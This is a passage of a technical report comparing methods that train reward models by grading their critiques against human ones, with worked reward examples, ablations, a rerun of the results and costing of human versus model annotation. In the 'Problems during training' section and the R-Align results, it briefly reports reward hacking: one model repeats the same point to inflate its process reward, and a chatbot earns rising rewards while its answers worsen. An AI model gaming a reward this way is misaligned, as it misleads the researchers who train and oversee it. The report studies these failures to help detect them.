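Li and colleagues replace the human list with a rubric of one to five points that a good critique of the pair should make. A second model, the verifier, checks whether the attempt states each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, then

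F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

and the reward for a right verdict is 1 + λ × F1. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a malformed output −1, as in RM-NLHF. This F1 ignores anything a critique adds beyond the rubric. A critique that listed every difference between two responses would lose nothing for its nitpicks, although the paper reports that critiques in fact stayed about as long as those from other training methods.

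### One group of four attempts

Suppose the rubric for the Tips advertisements contains the annotators' four reasons, which were the missing product name, the hashtags, the length limit, and the missing "play in advance". A model assesses the pair four times:

1. It chooses B because A omits the product name and exceeds 100 characters. Two points match and two are missing, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.667.
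2. It chooses B because A omits the product name, but adds that both responses keep to the length limit. One point matches, two are missing and one is incorrect, so F1 is 2/6, or 0.333.
3. It chooses A.
4. It chooses A again.

If λ is 1, EnGRICH gives these attempts rewards of 1.667, 1.333, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.75. Under outcome reward alone, they get 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Li and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are:

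| Attempt | Outcome reward alone | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|
| 1, right verdict and better critique | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| 2, right verdict and worse critique | 0.5 | 0.583 |
| 3, wrong verdict | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 4, wrong verdict | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Outcome reward gives the first two attempts the same reward, even though the second makes a false claim about length. EnGRICH still makes the second attempt more likely, because its verdict is right, but rewards the first a third of a point more. The attempts with wrong verdicts also fall further below the average, because those with right verdicts raised it.

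With the same λ, RM-NLHF would give these attempts 2, 1, 0 and 0, since only the first has an F1 above 0.5. Multiplying AP by outcome would give 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. After division by the standard deviation, both sets of rewards produce the same advantages, about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the second attempt's advantage is only a fifth of the first's.

The formulas differ more when a critique is sound but the annotators' list of reasons is incomplete. Suppose an attempt chooses B for a true reason that the annotators missed and mentions none of their reasons. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH still give it a reward of 1. Multiplication gives it 0, the same as a wrong verdict, and so does *R-Align* if the reference doesn't contain that reason. Non-experts' critiques often miss faults, so when a project's answer key comes from non-experts, adding a bonus for the critique looks safer than multiplying.

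Process reward also helps when all the attempts are right. Outcome reward then gives every attempt an advantage of zero, but the model can still learn from differences in F1. If two attempts have an F1 of 0.667 and two have 0.333, EnGRICH gives them advantages of 0.167 and −0.167. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into 1 and −1, a gap as large as the one between right and wrong verdicts in an evenly split group. Whether to divide matters because dividing can make a small difference between two critiques count as much as the verdict.

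### Why a wrong verdict earns nothing

All four methods withhold credit for the critique when the verdict is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that incorrect verdicts almost always came with incorrect critiques, so most credit given in those cases would go to matches that don't mean much. A model could also earn credit for its critiques while neglecting the verdict, as happened when Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on AP alone. Under EnGRICH's formula, any right verdict scores at least 1 point more than any wrong one, regardless of critique quality, so training can't reward a model for giving up accuracy to write better critiques.

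Withholding credit from critiques with wrong verdicts has a small measured benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a version of RM-NLHF that credited those critiques too, and it averaged 62.8% accuracy on seven benchmarks, against 64.8% for the standard version. The 64.8% appears to be an error, because the seven scores printed beside it average 63.4%. That would reduce the gap to 0.6 points, and the version that gave credit did better on two benchmarks. However, this version's process reward stalled or declined late in training, which is a better reason to withhold credit.

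The rule rewards the wrong verdict when the human label is wrong. Most non-experts will miss a subtle fault such as the one in the "/safedir" code, and their preference label may then favour the faulty response. A model that finds the fault and picks the other response gets no reward, while a model that misses it gets full outcome reward, plus more for giving the annotators' reasons. Better critiques can't correct this if the labels come from the same people, so the pairs most worth an expert's time are those where a strong model gives specific evidence for the opposite verdict.

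### Pairs without a human critique

Most preference pairs have a label but no critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained RM-NLHF on 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 (22%) had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. In a smaller experiment, they split HelpSteer3 in half and used process reward for one half and outcome reward for the other. This model did worse than one trained with outcome reward on both halves. They attribute this to inconsistent rewards, but didn't test that explanation separately.

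For pairs without a human critique, a second model, MetaRM, reads the pair and the generated critique and predicts the reward the critique would have earned if a human critique had been available. MetaRM is trained on critiques that the main method has already graded. If the verdict is right, the reward is MetaRM's prediction or 1, whichever is higher.

As the reward model learns, its critiques become different from those MetaRM was trained on, so the researchers update MetaRM at every step before using it. In the half-and-half experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 53.5% without MetaRM, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated MetaRM. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%.

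EnGRICH trains a rubric generator. Qwen3.7-Max, a large commercial model, first turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a rubric. The generator learns to write such rubrics from only the prompt and the two responses, then writes rubrics for all 60,000 pairs. The human critiques therefore affect the reward model only through the generator.

The generator keeps training alongside the reward model. Its rubrics are used to score the reward model's attempts, and it gets a higher reward when those scores put the attempts in the right order. For pairs with a human critique, attempts should be ranked first by whether the verdict is correct, then by how well they match the human-derived rubric. For other pairs, correct verdicts only need to rank above wrong ones.

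EnGRICH also handles groups in which all eight attempts pick the wrong winner, which normally teach the model nothing. It takes one of these attempts, shows the model the rubric and the points the critique missed or got wrong, and prompts it for another assessment without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the old attempt. With an F1 of 0.5 and λ at 1, the new assessment would have an advantage of 1.31 and the other seven attempts −0.19 each. Training then treats it as if the model had written it without help. The verdict is the only test for accepting it, though, so a lucky guess can be accepted here too, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

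They removed parts of the method one at a time with Gemma 3 12B. The averages below come from their seven benchmark scores:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3% |
| Without new assessments for all-wrong groups | 69.3% |
| Without the reward for F1 | 68.2% |
| Outcome reward alone | 67.4% |
| With critique-based help only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.4% |
| With a rubric generator that stops learning after imitation | 66.7% |

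The last two rows are the most informative for anyone buying critiques. Using a critique-based reward on a fifth of the pairs did not improve accuracy, and a generator trained only to imitate human-derived rubrics did slightly worse than using no critiques. EnGRICH had an advantage only when the generator was trained further on preference labels and wrote rubrics for the other 48,000 pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from using the labels better rather than from what the annotators wrote.

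Critique quality improved more consistently. The share of correct verdicts that came with faulty critiques was 25.8% without the reward for F1, 22.1% when critique-based help covered only the critiqued pairs, and 17.1% with the full method. GPT-5.5 judged these critiques against human ones, so the figures measure agreement with annotators.

### Gains over outcome reward

Each team trained the same starting model with outcome reward alone and with its own method, then compared the results on benchmarks it chose. The accuracies below are averages over those benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

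| Method | Starting model | Outcome reward alone | With critiques | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6% | 63.4% | 1.9 |
| AP × outcome | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 6.1 |
| AP × outcome | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% | 4.3 |
| *R-Align* | Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.5% | 0.2 |
| *R-Align* | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 1.6 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% | 3.3 |
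| EnGRICH | Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 70.3% | 2.9 |

The RM-NLHF row uses the average of the printed scores; the paper's own average would make the gain 3.2 points. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, from 0.4 points on LitBench to 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for the best outcome-reward model of that size in the comparison. But all the outcome-reward models of that size came from other teams and learned from different data, so the larger model adds little evidence about critiques.

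Wang, Liu and colleagues report the largest gains for AP × outcome. They trained on HelpSteer3 and changed only the reward. The models improved most on JudgeBench, where the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 70.0% to 79.1% and the larger one from 75.7% to 82.0%. On RM-Bench, they gained 3.1 and 2.2 points. Models trained with either reward earned almost the same outcome reward during training, so the critiques made little difference to how well they predicted the training labels. The critiques helped on unfamiliar pairs, where a model that had learned shortcuts would fail.

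*R-Align* is weaker evidence about human critiques because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for every training pair, and only those for HelpSteer3 drew on human reviews. Accuracy also barely changed on most benchmarks, though it rose from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The critiques changed much more, and on HelpSteer3 the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons was 40.0% before training, 46.9% after training on outcome reward, and 29.2% with *R-Align*.

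### Chatbots trained with these reward models

Reward models are usually built to train chatbots, and all four teams used theirs that way. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a chatbot for 100 steps, one with RM-NLHF as its reward model and one with the outcome-reward version. On Arena Hard, the RM-NLHF copy won 52% of comparisons between the two, lost 39% and tied the rest, averaged over four AI judges. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge: Gemini 3 Pro preferred the RM-NLHF copy by 23 points and Kimi K2.5 by only 6. That copy also wrote shorter answers, so it didn't win by being wordier.

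The same team used its reward models to choose the best of several answers to programming problems from HumanEval+. A single answer was correct 77.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when RM-NLHF chose among eight answers, but fell slightly, to 75.0%, when the outcome-reward model chose. On Arena Hard, the two reward models performed almost equally.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found a clear difference on creative writing. The chatbot scored 69.1 after training with AP × outcome and 62.0 after training with outcome reward, with margins of error under 2 points. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative requests often contain small requirements, such as a word limit, that an outcome-trained reward model doesn't check.

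*R-Align* compares two reward models with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got steadily higher rewards as its answers became worse.

Across the reward models the team tested, the share of pairs with both a right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the chatbot's later performance, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the team's own, and probably overstate the relationship, but the gap between them is still striking.

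Chatbots trained with the smaller and larger *R-Align* reward models averaged 59.7 and 61.7 on eight tests, against 57.6 and 59.4 with outcome reward. An untrained Qwen3-8B used as the reward model reached 58.1, so outcome training made the smaller reward model slightly worse for training chatbots, even though it raised or held the model's accuracy on every benchmark. The gains from *R-Align* were uneven, and the score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 32.0 before any training to 26.9 with the smaller *R-Align* model.

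### A rerun that found almost no gain

Li and colleagues also trained RM-NLHF and AP × outcome themselves, as baselines for EnGRICH. They call the second one RC-GRPO.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other. Based on the number of test items, the standard error of each average is roughly half a point, so these differences could easily be noise, while EnGRICH's 3-point gains are unlikely to be. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which can be larger.

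The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain why RM-NLHF did better in its own paper than in the rerun. On the six benchmarks both papers used, RM-NLHF's gain was 1.8 points in the original experiment but 0.3 and −0.2 in the rerun. The rerun also didn't reproduce the finding that RM-NLHF produces better chatbots. Chatbots trained with RM-NLHF scored 19.7 on Arena Hard, compared with 19.2 for those trained with outcome reward, and 40.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.5.

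Differences in models and data are more likely reasons:

| | Original RM-NLHF | Li and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length | Qwen3-4B with long reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 12B |
| Accuracy before training | 52.1% | 62.9% and 63.1% |
| Gain from outcome reward alone | 9.4 points | 3.0 and 4.3 points |
| Pairs | 164,062 | 60,000 |
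| Pairs with human critiques | 36,255 | 12,000 |
| Passes over the data | about 1.9 | 1 |

The original model started barely above chance and had much more to learn from human critiques, including what to look for in a response. The rerun's models had probably learned more of this already. They also trained on only a third as many critiques and, counting repeated passes, about a fifth as many training pairs. A method that trains a second model to predict critique quality may need more data.

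The teams may also have differed in how carefully they tuned the method. Researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on baselines, and a badly chosen process weight can make a useful reward look useless. Weak tuning could also have hurt the outcome-reward baseline, because Wang, Wang and colleagues tuned only RM-NLHF.

The result for RC-GRPO is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained it for one pass, and only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques because it can't use the others. It nearly matched a model trained on all 60,000 labels. The critiques may have made up for the missing labels, but the paper has no run with outcome reward on the same 12,000 pairs, and such a run might have done just as well. The rerun therefore doesn't contradict the gains in Wang, Liu and colleagues' paper, where both versions learned from the same dataset.

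On this evidence, grading a reward model's critiques against human ones reliably changes how the model explains its verdicts. Whether the verdicts also become more accurate seems to depend on the starting model and on how the method treats pairs without critiques. EnGRICH had the largest gains in a test with several competing methods, but that test is only weeks old and comes from EnGRICH's own developers. To find out whether its critiques help, a team should train on the same pairs with and without them, at least three times each, because a lucky run can produce a gain of about 1 or 2 points.

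### Problems during training

A model can raise its process reward without writing better critiques. Switching from recall to F1 stopped Wang, Wang and colleagues' model from listing far too many points, but in longer training runs it repeated the same point many times. Critiques became very long, process reward rose and outcome reward fell. The researchers fixed this by telling the matching model to check for repetition first. Plotting process reward, outcome reward and critique length together can reveal such problems, since any one of them alone may look normal.

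MetaRM can fail in the same way. When the researchers rewarded only its predictions and dropped the reward for the right verdict, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.8%, against 55.5% with both rewards. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and from 52.0% to 35.6% on RewardBench 2. Anyone who tested only the 7-billion-parameter model would have wrongly concluded that the verdict reward could be dropped.

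Grading also takes time and money. For the 7-billion-parameter model, one training step took 156 seconds with outcome reward and 289 seconds with RM-NLHF. Grading while new critiques were being written cut the RM-NLHF step to 196 seconds, and for the 32-billion-parameter model the extra time was 17%. RM-NLHF sends each attempt on a critiqued pair to GPT-5 mini for matching, which comes to roughly half a million requests with eight attempts per pair and the paper's training schedule. EnGRICH avoids most of this expense by training its own verifier beforehand. It uses the commercial model only to prepare rubrics and sample labels, and once training ends, the reward model works without any of these helpers.

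## How many critiques to buy, and from whom

EnGRICH's rubric generator learned from human critiques of 12,000 pairs and then wrote rubrics for 48,000 more. A project with such a generator may therefore be able to buy fewer critiques. Li and colleagues tested this by retraining with critiques available for 0, 3,000, 6,000 or all 12,000 pairs.

### Results with fewer critiques

Every run used the same 60,000 labeled pairs, and each smaller set of critiques was a subset of the next larger one. In the run without critiques, the rubric generator and the verifier started as untrained copies of the base model, and the generator learned only from preference labels.

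With Qwen3-4B, the reward model's accuracy, the quality of its critiques and the correctness of the generator's rubrics all improved as the number of critiques rose. Li and colleagues report gains even with few critiques. The full method beat outcome reward by 3.3 points, so the three increases in the number of critiques added at most 3.3 points in total, unless the run without critiques did worse than outcome reward. A single training run can gain a point by chance, so the steady rise across all four runs is better evidence that more critiques help than the gain from any one increase.

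The extra critiques mainly helped the generator. The verifier was about as accurate with few critiques as with many, and Li and colleagues suggest that the base model could verify without training. To grade the generator, they had GPT-5.5 check rubrics for 200 pairs, half from HelpSteer3 and half from RM-Bench, and counted a rubric as correct only if every point in it was true. Because this measure ignores omissions, a rubric with one safe point scores higher than one with five good points and one mistake, so we can't tell whether more critiques made the generator more observant.

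Nearly half of the 12,000 critiqued pairs (5,816) came from the General part of HelpSteer3, whose annotators needed no credentials. The rest were 2,717 code, 1,931 multilingual and 1,536 STEM pairs. The experiment varied the number of critiques but not the mix, so it doesn't show whether 3,000 critiques from specialists would be as useful as 6,000 from the general pool.

Wang, Wang and colleagues hid half of HelpSteer3's critiques, roughly 19,000, and used MetaRM to predict the missing process rewards. When they kept updating MetaRM while training the reward model, the reward model did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every pair. But both halves came from the same vendors, guidelines and kinds of prompt, so MetaRM was predicting rewards for data similar to what it had learned from. The researchers warn that the result may not hold on other data, for example where tastes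 differ by region or culture.

Their main training run also used other data, with MetaRM grading about 128,000 pairs from sources covering areas including mathematics, safety and creative writing. To test whether MetaRM needed to learn from those sources too, the researchers gave it crude targets for them, based only on whether the verdict was right. The reward model then scored less than a point lower on each of six benchmarks and 2.9 points higher on the seventh. The researchers conclude that HelpSteer3's critiques transfer well enough alone. The averages of the printed scores are almost equal (63.3% with the extra targets and 63.4% without), so the safer conclusion is that crude targets didn't help. Testing the transfer properly would require human critiques of the other data.

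### Critiques for only part of the data

In the same half-and-half experiment, a reward model that received process reward only on the critiqued half did worse than one that received none. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a fifth of the pairs critiqued and got different results with their two models. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Pairs with a critique-based reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
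|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Only the 12,000 with human critiques | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| All 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Partial coverage gave Qwen3-4B less than half of the gain from full coverage and gave Gemma no gain. Qwen3-4B's critique quality followed a similar pattern. Its share of right verdicts with faulty critiques was 34.2% without the reward for F1, 32.7% with partial coverage and 28.1% with full coverage.

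A team that can't extend the reward to uncritiqued pairs therefore has little reason to mix critiqued and uncritiqued pairs. It could train only on the critiqued pairs, as *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* did, or save the critiques for checking labels and building a test set. A team that can extend the reward should buy critiques in batches. It could train on 3,000, then keep doubling the number and retraining until neither accuracy nor critique quality improves by more than the variation between repeated runs.

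### What a critique costs

A critique costs the annotator's hourly pay times the hours it takes, plus the vendor's fee. That time ranges from 15 minutes for the quickest experts in Xu and colleagues' study to about 50 minutes for OpenAI's code reviewers, so a project team should time a trial before setting a price per item.

The remaining figures in this calculation are invented, and a project should replace them with its own. Suppose a non-expert earns $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write a critique, so each critique costs $10. One critique for each of 12,000 pairs then costs $120,000, and three for each pair cost $360,000. Suppose also that an expert's critique costs $50 and that the expert notices a serious fault 70% of the time.

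A non-expert has a 20% chance of noticing an ordinary fault, such as a summary that changes a date. The chance that five non-experts all miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one notices it 67% of the time. If noticing the fault takes professional knowledge, each non-expert's chance might be only 2%.

| Who critiques the response | Cost | Finds an ordinary fault | Finds a fault that takes professional knowledge |
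|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | $10 | 20% | 2% |
| Five non-experts | $50 | 67% | 10% |
| Sixty non-experts | $600 | almost 100% | 70% |
| One expert | $50 | 70% | 70% |

Five non-experts cost the same as one expert and do about as well on ordinary faults. Matching the expert on faults that require professional knowledge would take sixty non-experts, at twelve times the cost.

At these prices, non-experts are the better buy only if each has at least a 21% chance of finding the fault. The threshold rises to 45% if an expert costs twice as much as a non-expert, and falls to 11% if an expert costs ten times as much. Specialists become better value as chatbots improve, because non-experts working just as carefully are less likely to find the errors in better responses. Lan and colleagues found that obvious errors made up only a fifth of the errors in high-quality responses.

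When a project mixes easy and hard items, an average detection rate can overstate how many errors several annotators will find together. Suppose non-experts find 38% of planted errors in the ordinary half and 2% in the professional half, for an average of 20%. Five of them then find 91% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the professional ones, or 50% overall, whereas applying the formula to the average predicts 67%. A project should therefore sort planted errors by type before calculating how many annotators to hire. The calculation also assumes that annotators miss errors independently, which isn't true of people who believe the same confidently stated falsehood.

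The best number of annotators also depends on what the critiques are for. With $50, a project could buy five critiques of one faulty response and find its fault 67% of the time, or buy one critique for each of five faulty responses and find one fault on average. The second choice is probably better for training a rubric generator, which learns from patterns across many pairs. But on average it leaves four of the five responses with a critique that misses the main fault, which would make a poor answer key for a test set. A test set needs several critics or an expert for each pair, even if this makes the set much smaller.

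### Critiques written by models

Model-written critiques cost far less. Suppose each critique uses 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including the prompt and both responses. At the prices that Wang, Wang and colleagues listed, 12,000 critiques would cost $720 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and $96 from GPT-5 mini. At the invented rates above, the same number of human critiques would cost $120,000, more than a hundred times as much as from either model.

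At that price, models can do much of the work a project would otherwise pay people for. They can read every response and list possible faults, the task non-experts do worst, though a person still has to remove any that the models invented. Models can also split critiques into separate reasons and match lists of reasons, and EnGRICH's rubric generator does part of the critics' work on the 48,000 pairs that no person critiqued.

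Errors can go undetected when a model also writes the answer key. In the futurize example, a model that treated the nonexistent option as real could write it into the key. An automatic check by the same model, or by one trained on similar text, would probably miss the error, so the project's measurements would improve while its reward model learned something false. Human annotators make mistakes too, but theirs are less likely to match the reward model's.

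In the 49-item test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a human reference cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes from 13 to 4, which gives a rough idea of how much such a reference adds. But the test measured how well models judge critiques, which is not quite the same as how well they write references.

A model's key also can't supply information about people that the model lacks. If annotators dislike a comforting message because it plays down the friend's loss, their critiques add that judgement to the training data. A model can only predict it from what it has already learned. This matters most for tone, humour and local custom, where people's reactions are the standard.

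In one run, EnGRICH's generator started without human-written reasons, but Li and colleagues still needed HelpSteer3's annotators to evaluate the result, because both of their measures of critique quality compare the reward model's critiques with human ones. A project that trains without human critiques should still buy a few hundred for testing, and people should write them without a model's draft.

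### Dividing the work

The best evidence on how to combine people and models comes from preference labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a set of 40 million preference pairs from public data and kept 26 million for training a family of scalar reward models. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. The work ran in eight rounds:

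1. People checked some pairs, using guidelines that a model had written for each pair, and produced trusted labels.
2. A group of language models labelled other pairs. For each pair, they saw similar examples that people had already labelled.
3. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels and tested it on the people's labels.
4. A search program looked for new pairs similar to those on which the reward model was wrong or unsure, and the next round started with those.

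The fourth step fetched the most new pairs where the reward model was weakest. The number depended on p, the reward model's probability that the response people preferred would win. The program fetched 8 similar pairs when p was 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when p was higher. A pair that the model got wrong brought in 8 new pairs, one with p at 0.6 brought in 4, and one with p at 0.95 brought in 1.

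The second stage used only models. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair kept it. Otherwise, the language models labeled the pair. A pair stayed only if a second reward model, trained only on labels that people had checked, also agreed with its label. This check matters because the first reward model's agreement is weak evidence when the model and the label may contain the same mistake.

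Liu and colleagues tested parts of the method in the first round. Average scores are for several reward-model benchmarks:

- Language models working alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points over its starting point.
- People improved it by 2.3 points.
- Showing the language models similar pairs labelled by people gave a gain of 0.9 points over language models without such examples.

A model given human examples therefore recovered part of the gain from human critiques, at far lower cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models' limited ability may partly explain their weak result. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones could narrow the gap.

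A separate experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model-written description of the task and guidelines for the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and language models as tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

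Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could easily be noise. The third gain is much larger. This suggests that a project with a fixed budget can benefit more from paying the same annotators for more time and better tools than from adding annotators. Under the protocol, annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and tell a model to run the code, but they were responsible for the verdict and could not leave it to a model.

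Quality also mattered more than volume. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. After training on about 290,000 checked pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

None of this involved written critiques, so applying it to them is an inference. A reasonable version would have people critique a few thousand varied pairs without a model's suggestions, train the reward model, and then collect more human critiques on pairs similar to those where its verdict or reasons were wrong. A rubric generator would write rubrics for the remaining pairs, and people would check a random sample of them, including some for pairs on which all the models agreed.

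### Who should write, by type of item

The numbers below are starting points based on the studies of what non-experts miss and the invented costs above, and a project should adjust them after a trial with planted errors. If each annotator finds a fault with probability p, the number of annotators needed to find it 80% of the time is log(0.2) / log(1 − p), rounded up. That is 3 annotators when p is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.3 and 8 when it is 0.2. When p is 0.02, the number is 80, and the project should hire an expert instead.

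| Type of item | Who writes the critique | Annotators per item | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, clarity and everyday advice | Non-experts from the population the chatbot serves | 3 | Another non-expert, for complaints that only one person made |
| Instructions such as length or format | One non-expert, after a model lists possible breaches | 1 | Software, for anything it can count |
| Facts that anyone can look up | Non-experts with a search engine, who give a source for each claim | 3 to 5 | Another non-expert who opens the source |
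| Code | Software engineers who run it | 1 or 2 | A model looks for missed bugs, and an engineer confirms them |
| Translation | Professional translators | 1 or 2 | Another translator, for major errors |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Practising professionals | 1, or 2 if an error could cause harm | Another professional |
| Test set, for any type | The best critics the project can afford, without a model's draft | 3 | An expert, who also judges true reasons missing from the list |
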